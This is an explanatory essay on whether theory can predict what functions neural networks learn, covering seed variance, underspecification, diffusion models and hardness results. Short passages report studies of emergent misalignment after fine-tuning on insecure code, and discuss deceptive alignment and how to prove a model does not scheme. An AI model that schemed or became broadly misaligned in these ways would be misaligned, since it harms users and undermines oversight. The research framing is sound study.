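The smallest network in ARC's case study has 10 parameters and handles sequences of two numbers. Its output is linear within each of six wedge-shaped regions of the input plane. In two of these regions, the weights on the two numbers should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong on a sliver of inputs covering about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or one part in 13,000. The measured error rate is very close to this. Estimating the error rate this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

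A 32-parameter network is 98.5% accurate on inputs of three numbers. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions it had to check, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network.

ARC failed on a network with 432 parameters, 16 hidden neurons and sequences of ten numbers. It worked out what five of the neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number up to the previous step. Most of the other eleven have dense connections, and the errors in ARC's approximations are more serious for more complex neurons. Checking every linear region is not feasible either, because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length.

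The trained network is right 95.3% of the time. ARC built a network by hand that has 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time. It uses a simple method, calculating the largest number in the sequence with each position left out in turn. But most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade one. Someone who predicted the learned algorithm by looking for a simple solution would therefore have been at best partly right.

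This difficulty matters for prediction because a theory needs some way to describe the functions it predicts. Frequencies and phases do this for modular addition. Nobody has found a comparable description of the 432-parameter network, even with every weight known, and ARC would regard just estimating its accuracy in a way that competes with sampling as a major breakthrough. To calculate the average accuracy over training runs, a theorist would need the accuracy of each function the network might learn as well as its probability.

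Even so, a distribution can be simpler than the functions in it. For instance, the infinite-width formula describes an ensemble in a few lines, although each network's weights look like noise. A theory might predict the typical accuracy of networks with 432 parameters without explaining any individual network. ARC considers an average over training seeds the better way to judge an estimation method, although it takes more computation. It has released five more networks of the same design for this purpose.

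A good description of a trained network is also not enough to predict which algorithm the next one will learn. Zhong and colleagues had a formula that explained almost all of the variation in the pizza network's scores, but they still had to train many transformers to find out which settings produce a pizza network.

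## Do repeated training runs end in the same function?

Two networks that learn modular addition from different seeds may use different frequencies and still give the same output for every input. A theory of learned functions can ignore such differences because it only concerns outputs. What it has to predict depends on how much the outputs vary between runs. If all runs end in nearly the same function, the theory only has to predict that function. If the runs fall into a few groups, it has to describe the groups and give their probabilities. If small details of a run determine which group it ends in, the theory may also have to model the course of training.

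### One weight, two outcomes

Repeated training runs can end in different functions even when a network has only one weight. Suppose the network computes f(x) = wx₁ + w²x₂, and the only training example is x = (0, 1) with label 1. Both w = 1 and w = −1 fit this example exactly, but they predict 1 and −1 respectively for the input (1, 0). If the training steps are tiny, w can't cross zero, so the sign of its starting value determines which solution training reaches.

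Larger steps can overshoot. With the loss ½(w² − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.25, each step changes w to w(1.5 − 0.5w²):

| Starting weight | Final weight |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1.732 | 1 |
| 1.732 to 2.148 | −1 |
| 2.148 to 2.221 | 1 |
| 2.221 to 2.234 | −1 |
| Above 2.236 | grows without limit |

For starting weights between 2.234 and 2.236, the outcome keeps alternating between the two functions, in bands that are each about a sixth as wide as the one before. A change of 0.001 in the starting weight can therefore reverse the final prediction. Individual runs can be very hard to predict for this reason, but their distribution is simple. If the starting weight is drawn from N(0, 1), each function has a probability of 48.7% by symmetry, and the other 2.5% of runs diverge.

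Even when runs agree, the function they learn can be hard to predict. In the infinite-width limit with feature learning, all runs learn the same function, but finding it requires solving for the kernel throughout training.

### High and low path dependence

Path dependence is how much the learned function depends on details of the training run, such as the random seed or what the network learned first. The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* contrasts high path dependence, where runs of the same setup can end in very different functions, with low path dependence, where similar setups reach essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early in training.

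If path dependence is low, a theory of inductive bias can compare finished functions by a fixed measure, such as their simplicity or the share of random weight settings that compute them. If it is high, the theory has to describe what a network must learn before it can learn something else, and how much each step lowers the loss. Order matters because learning one feature early may remove the error that would have led the network to learn another.

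The talk describes a continuum between high and low path dependence and leans slightly towards low. It cites, as part of its evidence, networks that grok an arithmetic task and all end up with the exact solution. This is weak evidence, because every sum has only one right answer, so all networks that find it must agree. The harder cases are those where the training data leave several answers open.

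### A hundred copies of one language model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

They then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The table gives the copies' accuracy on ordinary test pairs and on three kinds of pair for which this shortcut fails. Random guessing would score 50% on these three.

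| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| "The judge thanked the actor" / "The actor thanked the judge" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| "The judge near the actor thanked the poet" / "The actor thanked the poet" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| "The judge was thanked by the actor" / "The judge thanked the actor" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On ordinary pairs, two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time. A theory that predicted one typical function would do well on those pairs, and also on the passive sentences in the last row, which almost every copy got wrong. It would help little with the sentences that had subject and object swapped.

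McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that training could equally well reach, so small details determine which one a run ends in. Later work found that the copies that used syntax and those that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins of the loss, as *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts. A theory of this fine-tuning would need to give the probability of reaching each basin, which so far has been estimated only by counting runs.

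Runs that would be equally accurate on unlimited data can still score differently on a small test set, because each makes mistakes on different borderline examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this noise from real differences in accuracy by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The estimated standard deviations on unlimited data were 0.21 and 2.08. The larger model's runs therefore differed in accuracy, while most of the variation in the smaller model's scores came from the test set. The smaller model's runs still made different mistakes, so they did not all learn the same function.

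No random seed seems to work best in general. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds, including the popular choice 42, on a range of language tasks and found that none was consistently better than the others.

### Equal scores, different functions

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training setup underspecified if it can return many different functions that do equally well on ordinary test data. They found such setups in medical imaging, language processing and several other fields.

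In one experiment, 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, were trained from different random seeds. Their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the original photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on the pixelated ones, so a developer couldn't have relied on the best ImageNet score to find the most robust copy.

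Copies with nearly the same accuracy can also differ on many individual images. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, the copies' accuracy averaged 25.9% and varied by only 0.2 points. Yet two copies gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 16% on ImageNet. Their answers were still not independent. Two copies agreed on 49% of the images but were each right on only 26%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%.

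Copies of a larger classifier, pretrained on far more images, disagreed with each other on 6% of ImageNet and 25% of ObjectNet. Better accuracy may partly explain the lower disagreement, but the copies also shared the same pretrained weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much scale alone helps.

D'Amour and colleagues also derived mathematically that training runs can agree in accuracy but learn different functions. They studied a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed, and let the number of neurons, the number of examples and the input dimension grow together in fixed proportions. Two networks with different random weights then have the same error on ordinary inputs, but their predictions are almost as unrelated as that error allows. Some small shift of the inputs roughly triples one network's error and barely affects the other's.

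### Pretraining with different seeds

Fine-tuning datasets are small, so pretraining on vast amounts of text might leave less to chance. To test this, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million weights. The seed determined both the starting weights and which text went into each batch.

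Accuracy on standard tests was much the same for all seeds of a given size, except for two of the ten largest models, both of which had loss spikes during training. Pairs of runs agreed less well on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For questions with four equally popular options, a score of 0.5 means giving the same answer 62.5% of the time. Agreement was higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models were much worse at the tests.

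Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, examined this pattern in the probabilities that the same models give each possible next word. At first all models learn how common each word is, which makes them more alike. Between about steps 256 and 2,000 they begin to use context, each in its own way, and become less alike even as they all get better at predicting text. After that the larger models slowly converge again, but the smallest hardly do.

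Agreement also depends on the word. Trained models agreed well on common words and on grammatical ones such as "the", and less well on nouns and verbs. On rare words, their predictions differed more than before training, when all the models gave nearly equal probabilities to every word. The sample of five seeds included one of the two outliers among the largest models, so it may understate how well normal runs of that size agree.

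A training run can fail to teach a model a whole skill. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tested five of the largest models on a task that requires identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something, and one model never learned it. Both outliers were among the five, so this may be another form of the same instability.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) measured the effect of training a three-billion-weight model on an artificial language of nested brackets before ordinary text, using only three seeds. Without this stage, the average test score was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for the three seeds. The stage raised it by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so one run would have been enough to predict the gain. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so one run could not have shown whether the stage helped.

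### Does unintended misalignment depend on the seed?

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated topics. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested for it in 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion weights, using several seeds. Only two models showed it consistently across seeds, and larger models were more susceptible. The other ten may include models that never showed it, so the count doesn't measure only variation between seeds. The misalignment appeared late in training, when the model had almost finished learning the narrow task, so the outcome also depends on when training stops.

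*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that the training path matters little once the model and data are fixed. It varied the learning schedule to look for alternative solutions, and found no strong run that was better aligned on other topics at a similar or lower training loss. A model's internal signals before fine-tuning also predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their link to misaligned behaviour, and three of the top five were the same in every fine-tuned model.

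These findings are compatible if the pretrained model and the data determine the direction in which fine-tuning changes behaviour, while the seed and stopping time affect how far it changes. None of the four papers tests this directly. If it is right, a theory could predict the kind of misalignment more easily than its probability.

### Diffusion models that draw the same picture

The strongest evidence of agreement comes from image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until a picture remains. If the steps add no further randomness, the trained model is a function from noise to pictures, and researchers can compare two models by giving them the same noise.

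Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared seven models of CIFAR-10 images that differed in architecture, training procedure and sampling method. Each model generated pictures from the same 10,000 noise images, and two models' pictures from the same noise counted as a match if a copy-detection program rated their similarity above 0.6. Even the least similar pair of models matched 70% of the time.

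The training task explains part of this. The network has to recover training images from noisy versions, and the noise spreads the examples over the whole input space. The loss therefore has a single best output for every input, whatever the seed. That output is the average of all the training images, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the input. For example, if images have one pixel, the two training images have the values 1 and −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then the best output for a noisy value of 0.5 is 0.46.

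A model that followed this formula exactly would only reproduce its training images, and Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on small datasets did this. With more data, agreement between models first fell and then recovered as they began to produce new images. The models that produce new images no longer reach the exact minimum of the training loss, but they all deviate from it in much the same way.

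In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) use a linear model to explain much of the remaining agreement. They trained networks on two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 face photographs. Given the same noise, the networks produced faces closer to each other than to any training photograph.

A linear denoiser can use only the average image and the covariances between pixels. If the photographs have variance λ along some direction, it multiplies a noisy image's deviation from the average along that direction by λ/(λ + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. The two sets of faces have almost the same averages and covariances, so they give almost the same function. When the researchers split the photographs so that these statistics differed, the networks agreed less.

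They also derived the mean and variance of the linear function over random datasets. Disagreement along a direction is proportional to λ/(λ + κ)², where κ is the noise variance adjusted for the limited amount of data. It peaks at λ = κ and shrinks as the dataset grows. This gives a closed-form distribution of learned functions, although the randomness comes from the choice of dataset rather than the seed. Deep networks followed the predictions qualitatively. Across individual images, however, closeness to the linear prediction correlated only 0.24 with agreement between networks, so the linear model leaves much of the variation unexplained.

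Agreement weakens when the inputs or the task change. When Zhang and colleagues used the models to fill in missing parts of pictures, models with similar architectures still agreed, but convolutional networks agreed much less with transformers. The researchers suggest this is because the task produces inputs unlike those in training. Two older kinds of image generator, GANs and VAEs, did not agree even on ordinary generation. Wang and colleagues point out that rotating the noise space in those models doesn't change the noise distribution. The training task therefore doesn't fix which noise should produce which picture.

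### Similar representations

Different networks might also represent inputs in similar ways internally. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that these representations become more alike as models grow, even between image and text models. Simon and colleagues consider such universality encouraging for theory, because behaviour shared by many systems should depend only on what they have in common.

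*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Some popular measures give wide networks high scores even if their representations are unrelated. For example, centred kernel alignment gives two layers of independent random signals on 1,000 inputs a score of about 0.09 out of 1 if each layer has 100 neurons, and 0.5 if each has 1,000. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs.

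Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one network and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After this correction, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs were near neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) responds that the match extends beyond small neighbourhoods if one compares which inputs are related across the whole dataset. It confirms that distances converge much less.

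In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), four runs of a small language model also shared most of their large-scale internal structure, though some differences remain unexplained. None of this implies equal outputs, because two networks may group the same inputs together and still give those groups different outputs. The comparisons also use ordinary inputs, on which functions tend to agree anyway.

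### Sensitivity to settings

A theory should also predict what happens when a developer changes a setting such as the learning rate. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained a network with 16 hidden neurons at every point on a fine grid of learning rates, one rate for each layer, keeping the data and starting weights fixed. The boundary between the points where training converged and those where it diverged showed new detail at every magnification, over more than ten orders of magnitude. This happened in all six variants of the experiment, including one with random batches and one with a single training example.

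The boundary of a simple region has dimension 1, and one that filled the plane would have dimension 2. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) gives Sohl-Dickstein's estimates as 1.17 to 1.98, and reports fractal-like boundaries for transformers too. For the linear model with one training example, the boundary is just a single learning-rate threshold. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) added cosine ripples to simple loss functions, and fractal boundaries appeared once the ripples were strong enough to make the loss non-convex (no longer a single bowl).

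This is a limited concern for typical training. The pictures show whether training diverges, not which function a successful run learns, and Sohl-Dickstein saw fractal structure only at the boundary. But the best settings usually lie near that boundary, so developers can't simply stay far from it.

The pictures also don't show probabilities, because the starting weights were fixed. In the one-weight network, the chance that a random start diverges is 2Φ(−√((1 + η)/η)) for learning rates η below 0.5. It rises smoothly, from 1.4% at η = 0.2 to 3.7% at η = 0.3, even though single runs near the boundary flip between outcomes. Averaging over seeds might smooth the boundary for larger networks too, but these experiments don't test that.

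### Which properties look stable?

In most setups, repeated runs give similar average accuracy on ordinary data and similar predictions for common words, and diffusion models generate similar images from the same noise. Answers to individual hard questions, predictions for rare words and behaviour on inputs that expose a shortcut vary much more. Roughly, a property is stable across runs if the data and the loss determine it.

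That rule has important exceptions. Training allowed the BERT copies to differ on both the swapped sentences and the passive ones, yet almost all of them failed on the passives, while their results on the swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. Evidently, inductive bias determined how the copies handled the passives, but their handling of the swaps depended on the seed. No existing theory could have predicted which behaviour would vary, and nobody knows whether a trait such as scheming would be consistent across runs.

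A few repeated runs can't show that training always ends in the same function. If ten runs all behave alike, a different outcome could still have a probability of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The limit rises to 63% for three runs and 95% for a single run, which is often all that a developer of a very large model can afford.

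## Are there reasons in principle why no usable formula can exist?

Training a network computes the function it learns, and repeating the training over many seeds gives the distribution. It is unclear whether another procedure could do this with less computation, or show more clearly how the distribution depends on the architecture, dataset and other inputs.

### Training as a general-purpose computer

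Some computations have no substantial shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems with inputs of length n can be solved in n³ steps but not in n². If training can carry out any computation of this kind, no formula can predict the result of every training run with much less work than the training itself.

Suppose that some algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that some network of polynomial size then reaches essentially the same accuracy when SGD trains it on one example at a time. The network's starting weights don't depend on which function in the class it has to learn, but they are carefully designed, not drawn at random.

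One part of the network does the calculations, and its design prevents SGD from changing it. Another part serves as memory, storing information in its weights. For each training example, the first part reads the example and the memory and computes what the imitated algorithm would store next. The network's structure then ensures that the gradient changes the right memory weights. The gradient vanishes whenever the network already gives the right label, so the network can't store anything from that example. Abbe and Sandon add random bits to the inputs so that these missed examples don't bias what the network learns.

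A formula that covered all architectures and initialisations would have to predict the output of every efficient learning algorithm without running it, because SGD can carry out any of them, given a suitable architecture and starting weights. For example, some starting weights make SGD carry out Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations. This method can learn a hidden parity function, which checks whether an unknown selection of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Each training example gives one equation about the selection, and solving the equations identifies it from slightly more examples than there are bits.

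The imitation is slower than the original algorithm by a polynomial factor, so the argument rules out only large speedups over training. It does not rule out a formula that is ten times as fast.

*Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020) gives another construction, in which gradient descent carries out the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) extends universality to larger batches and to gradient descent on the full dataset, provided the computer calculates the gradients precisely enough.

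Nobody trains networks like these in practice. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, point out that ordinary architectures have no hand-built memory. Their random starting weights treat many inputs alike, and this symmetry carries over to the result of training. For example, if one rotates all the inputs to a fully connected network with normally distributed starting weights, SGD is as likely to learn the correspondingly rotated function as it was to learn the original. One can derive this exact fact about the distribution of learned functions without analysing the training path.

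The symmetry also limits what a network can learn. A network that can learn one function efficiently can also learn every rotated or rearranged version of it, so it can't learn the function efficiently if these versions together are too varied for gradient descent. For inputs whose components are +1 or −1, Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that slightly noisy gradient descent on a fully connected network can do noticeably better than guessing only if the label is correlated with a product of a few components, or of all but a few. They also show that SGD can't train such a network to add its inputs modulo 8 from noisy labels in polynomial time, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard.

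Ordinary fully connected networks therefore can't imitate every efficient algorithm, so a formula for them wouldn't have to predict every one. This means the universality argument doesn't rule out such a formula, but one may still not exist, because a network that is far from universal can still be hard to predict.

A failure to learn sometimes makes the outcome easier to predict. Abbe and Sandon show that noisy gradient descent on the full dataset can't learn a hidden parity in polynomial time, because the gradients for different parities are almost the same and a tiny amount of noise hides the difference. Training on a typical parity therefore gives nearly the same distribution of networks as training on random labels, so a theorist could predict this distribution without knowing the parity.

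### What the hardness theorems prove

Computer scientists have also proved that several problems related to training are hard, but most of these problems differ from predicting the learned function.

One group of theorems is about how hard it is to find the best possible weights. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most experts believe that no such method exists. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) shows that finding the best weights for a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard even if the inputs have only two components. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with a second output, deciding whether any weights fit the data exactly is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial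 equation with whole-number coefficients has a real solution, which is probably harder still. Some datasets can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights.

These theorems are about whether good weights exist, not where gradient descent ends up. If the experts are right, gradient descent must sometimes stop short of the best weights, and a theory of learned functions would have to predict where it stops. The hardness also depends on the number of neurons. As Bertschinger and colleagues note, a network with more hidden neurons than examples can fit any dataset that doesn't pair the same input with different outputs.

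Finding a point where gradient descent would stop can also be hard. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) gives strong evidence that no polynomial-time method can find one in general, even for functions of two variables on a square. But this result applies only when the required precision is exponentially fine. At more modest precision, gradient descent itself finds a stopping point in polynomial time. The result also concerns the problem of finding any stopping point, whereas a theory of training has to predict which ones training reaches and how often.

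Similar results hold for losses used in practice. Contrastive learning trains a network to place similar items close together. *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (2025) shows that gradient methods can need exponential time to reach a local optimum. *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (2026) shows that for small convolutional networks, even checking whether given weights are a stationary point can be hard. The paper adds that faster methods may exist for typical cases.

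The theorem that comes closest to ruling out a formula is about the training path. *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) encodes a computer program as a dataset. A weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false and 0 for a value not yet set. Training on a short sequence of examples copies a value, clears it, or combines two values in a logical operation. Gradient descent runs the program by processing the examples one at a time in a fixed order, and repeats it with each pass over the dataset.

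Given such a dataset and starting weights of zero, it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether training will ever make the first weight positive. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding who can force a win in a version of chess for boards of any size. The proof is for a simple linear classifier, and a version of it covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

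The theorem is about whether the first weight ever becomes positive, which may happen only after exponentially many passes. For any number of passes that a developer could complete, running the training answers the question, so the theorem doesn't show that prediction takes more work than training. However, a single pass can evaluate any logical circuit, and computer scientists believe that many processors working at once can't in general do this much faster than one. If so, no formula can give the result of every training run in a few steps, however many processors evaluate it.

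Even in this construction, a rough prediction is easy, because the linear classifier has a single best solution and Chatziafratis and colleagues note that the weights come close to it over time. The complexity appears only in the fine detail. Chatziafratis and colleagues also explain that ordinary linear least squares seems too simple for such a construction. This is consistent with the exact solution for linear models.

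### Do the worst cases matter?

All these theorems concern worst cases. They show that no fast method works for every dataset and architecture, but a method might still work for all the setups people use. Chatziafratis and colleagues had to choose every example, and its place in the training order, to make training run a program. Training on photographs in random order is very different. Similarly, software solves many large instances of NP-hard problems well, because the instances people care about are rarely the worst ones.

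Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that worst cases, though clearly unrealistic, rule out any explanation of successful training that would apply to every target function. For example, networks can represent parity but can't learn it efficiently by gradient descent, so an explanation must use some property that practical targets have and parity lacks.

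They also point out that the best-understood models avoid this difficulty. Deep linear networks can't represent any function that is hard to learn. A kernel method, such as the infinite-width formula, takes about as much work to evaluate as to train, so it can't represent a function that is quick to evaluate but slow to learn. The exact solutions for these models are therefore weak evidence that similar formulas exist for networks in which learning can be hard.

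Furman and colleagues propose a model without this gap, the tree tensor network, which combines its inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree. It can compute parity, and they prove it has no bad local minima among solutions whose weights are no larger than necessary. The difficulty can come from saddle points, which are flat places where the loss can still fall in some direction. For parity with 20 inputs, the loss near one such point falls no faster than the tenth power of the distance, so a move of 0.1 lowers it by at most about one ten-billionth, up to a constant factor. This connects the difficulty of a target to the shape of the loss, but doesn't yet predict what training will learn.

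*What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (Wolfram, 2024) concludes more broadly that machine learning finds computationally irreducible processes that happen to work, and that in general nobody will be able to explain how. A process is computationally irreducible if no method gives its outcome faster than following every step. Wolfram based this conclusion on experiments in which he replaced neural networks with grids of very simple rules and randomly mutated the rules until they performed a task. The solutions looked complicated and had no evident plan.

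Wolfram allows for "pockets" of reducibility. Gases, for example, obey simple laws even though the motion of their molecules is irreducible. He leaves open whether the pockets in machine learning include anything we care about.

This is a conjecture, not an impossibility result, because a complicated picture doesn't rule out a shortcut. It also concerns how individual networks work, and a distribution can be simple even when individual runs are not, as in the one-weight network that ends at 1 or −1.

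### How much information does a trained network hold?

A model trained on a very large amount of text holds a lot of information about it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) explains that any model that predicts text can also compress it. A word to which the model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to store. If the model typically gives the next word a probability of 1/4, it needs about two bits per word, whereas a model that gave 65,536 words equal probability would need 16.

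Some of this information cannot be compressed. Suppose a model can correctly output the birthdays of a million people. Birthdays follow no rule, so any complete description of the model's function must include about 8.5 million bits, or roughly a megabyte, for these facts alone.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that trained networks in general are hard to describe compactly. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet below about 100,000 numbers. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the world's many peculiarities. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them, but neither fact follows from a general principle.

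A formula for the learned function can take the dataset as an input, so it doesn't have to contain all this itself. The infinite-width formula fits on one line for any dataset, and if the dataset contains a million birthdays, the function it gives contains them too. Lillicrap and Kording similarly think that researchers can understand the architecture, loss and learning rule, which have short descriptions, even if nobody ever understands the weights.

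But a short description can take a long time to use. Given the dataset, the training code and the seed are already a fairly short description of the function a large language model learns. Getting the function from this description requires training the model. We therefore can't tell from information content whether a faster procedure exists.

It does count against theories that replace the dataset with a few summary statistics, at least for behaviour that depends on particular facts. Lillicrap and Kording criticise the popular comparison with gases for this reason. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of everything that has happened since birth, and they expect trained networks to be similarly hard to summarise.

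### No free lunch

Suppose a learner sees the correct labels for six of the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no inputs. There are four ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets one of the two right on average across the four. The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this example. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives two versions. In one, every learner's accuracy on unseen examples is 50% when averaged over all possible yes-or-no labellings. In the other, for every learner there is a task on which it probably does badly but another learner would do perfectly.

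Any derivation of good generalisation must therefore use some fact about the data, not just the architecture, initialisation, algorithm and loss.

However, the theorem doesn't rule out predicting the learned function. A network learns from its training examples, so the correct labels of other inputs don't affect what it learns. In the example above, a theory could predict exactly how the learner will label the two unseen combinations, and the prediction would hold in all four cases. Only the learner's accuracy would differ between them. Predicting accuracy also requires correct labels for a test set, which developers often have.

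Goldblum and colleagues object to the theorem's assumption that all labellings are equally likely. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. At most about one in 500,000 random bit strings can be compressed by 20 bits or more, whereas real datasets can usually be compressed far more. Networks also seem to favour simplicity. When they rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, convolutional networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones. Language models with random weights also favoured simple continuations of number sequences.

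This helps explain why learning is possible, but it is too vague to predict what a network will learn. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Simplicity in this sense is also not enough for learning, as parity shows. Some narrower property must separate practical targets from parity, but nobody can yet state what it is.

Simon and colleagues list some regularities that many datasets share. In many languages, word frequencies follow a power law. Images and sounds have similar power-law spectra, and both text and images have parts made up of smaller parts. They regard a theory of natural data as an open problem.

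A formula that uses the actual dataset doesn't need a theory of data. But for wide networks that learn features, the equations that use the actual dataset are too slow for realistic datasets, and faster methods usually replace the dataset with a simple distribution. The lack of a theory of data is therefore mainly an obstacle to a formula that is fast to compute.

### Decades without a theory

Researchers have sought a theory of deep learning for decades, and some people take their failure as evidence that there isn't one. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical successes are recent and have provided many new phenomena to study. They add that far more people, from a wider range of fields, now work on the problem, and that most major sciences took decades to develop. These are good reasons to keep looking, but they would hold even if no such theory existed.

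Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are very primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues concede that closing the gap will be hard and take a long time, but they expect theories of individual components to be useful in the meantime. Their examples include rules for adjusting learning rates as models grow, new optimisers, and methods based on the neural tangent kernel for tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples.

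Critics of the paper find this record weak because, they say, most of the theory explains results that experimenters already knew. They consider the rules for adjusting learning rates the main exception, but say that one can also find these by experiment or from a simple model with linear layers. The criticism seems fair when the goal is to predict learned functions, because a rule for choosing the learning rate helps a developer train a model but doesn't predict which function the model will learn.

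Simon and colleagues argue that the field needs theories of both training and data, in reply to those who want a theory of data instead. One critic disagrees, arguing that we would have learned more about the strongest models from such sophisticated work on training if the answer lay there. Another commentator replies that generalisation also depends on the learner. For example, a learner that answers "no" to every question outside its training set will generalise badly from almost any data. The cow-on-sand example supports this reply, because changing only the algorithm raised the success rate.

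### Would better mathematicians help?

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues also considered the objection that human work on the theory is pointless because AI will understand itself before people do. They replied that theory is already useful, that people will need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI, and that AI working alone was unlikely to suddenly solve the problem. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so the last of these replies now looks weaker.

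Mathematical skill could supply much of what is missing, perhaps including a general solvable model of deep nonlinear networks, proofs of the rules behind the scaling arguments, and faster ways to solve the equations for a moving kernel. AI systems could also derive a separate formula for each new architecture, which would weaken the "curse of details". Even a formula thousands of pages long would be usable if a computer could evaluate it with less computation than training. People could trust a derivation too long to read if software had checked every step, as it has for the two main theorems of Furman and colleagues.

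But no amount of skill can produce a formula that saves a great deal of work on every possible setup, because SGD can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. The PSPACE result rests on an unproven conjecture, which AI might settle, but hardly anyone expects it to be false. Even the best mathematicians would therefore have to restrict the theory to some class of ordinary setups. If a behaviour depends on a few unusual documents in the dataset, no amount of reasoning can predict it without reading them.

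The problem also differs from famous conjectures because nobody has stated it precisely. To prove that a training setup rarely produces a scheming AI, a researcher must first define scheming as a property of the learned function and state assumptions about the data. A proof from false assumptions would not apply to the real model. Checking the assumptions requires experiments, and for the largest models, both the cost of training and a shortage of ideas limit these.

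## Would predicting part of the function be enough?

The arguments against a usable formula are strongest when the formula has to cover every training setup and every detail of the learned function. But a developer may only want to know a model's average error, how its answers would change without some of the training data, or how often a trained network will do something catastrophic. Researchers have made more progress on these questions than on predicting the full distribution.

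### Averages and the order of learning

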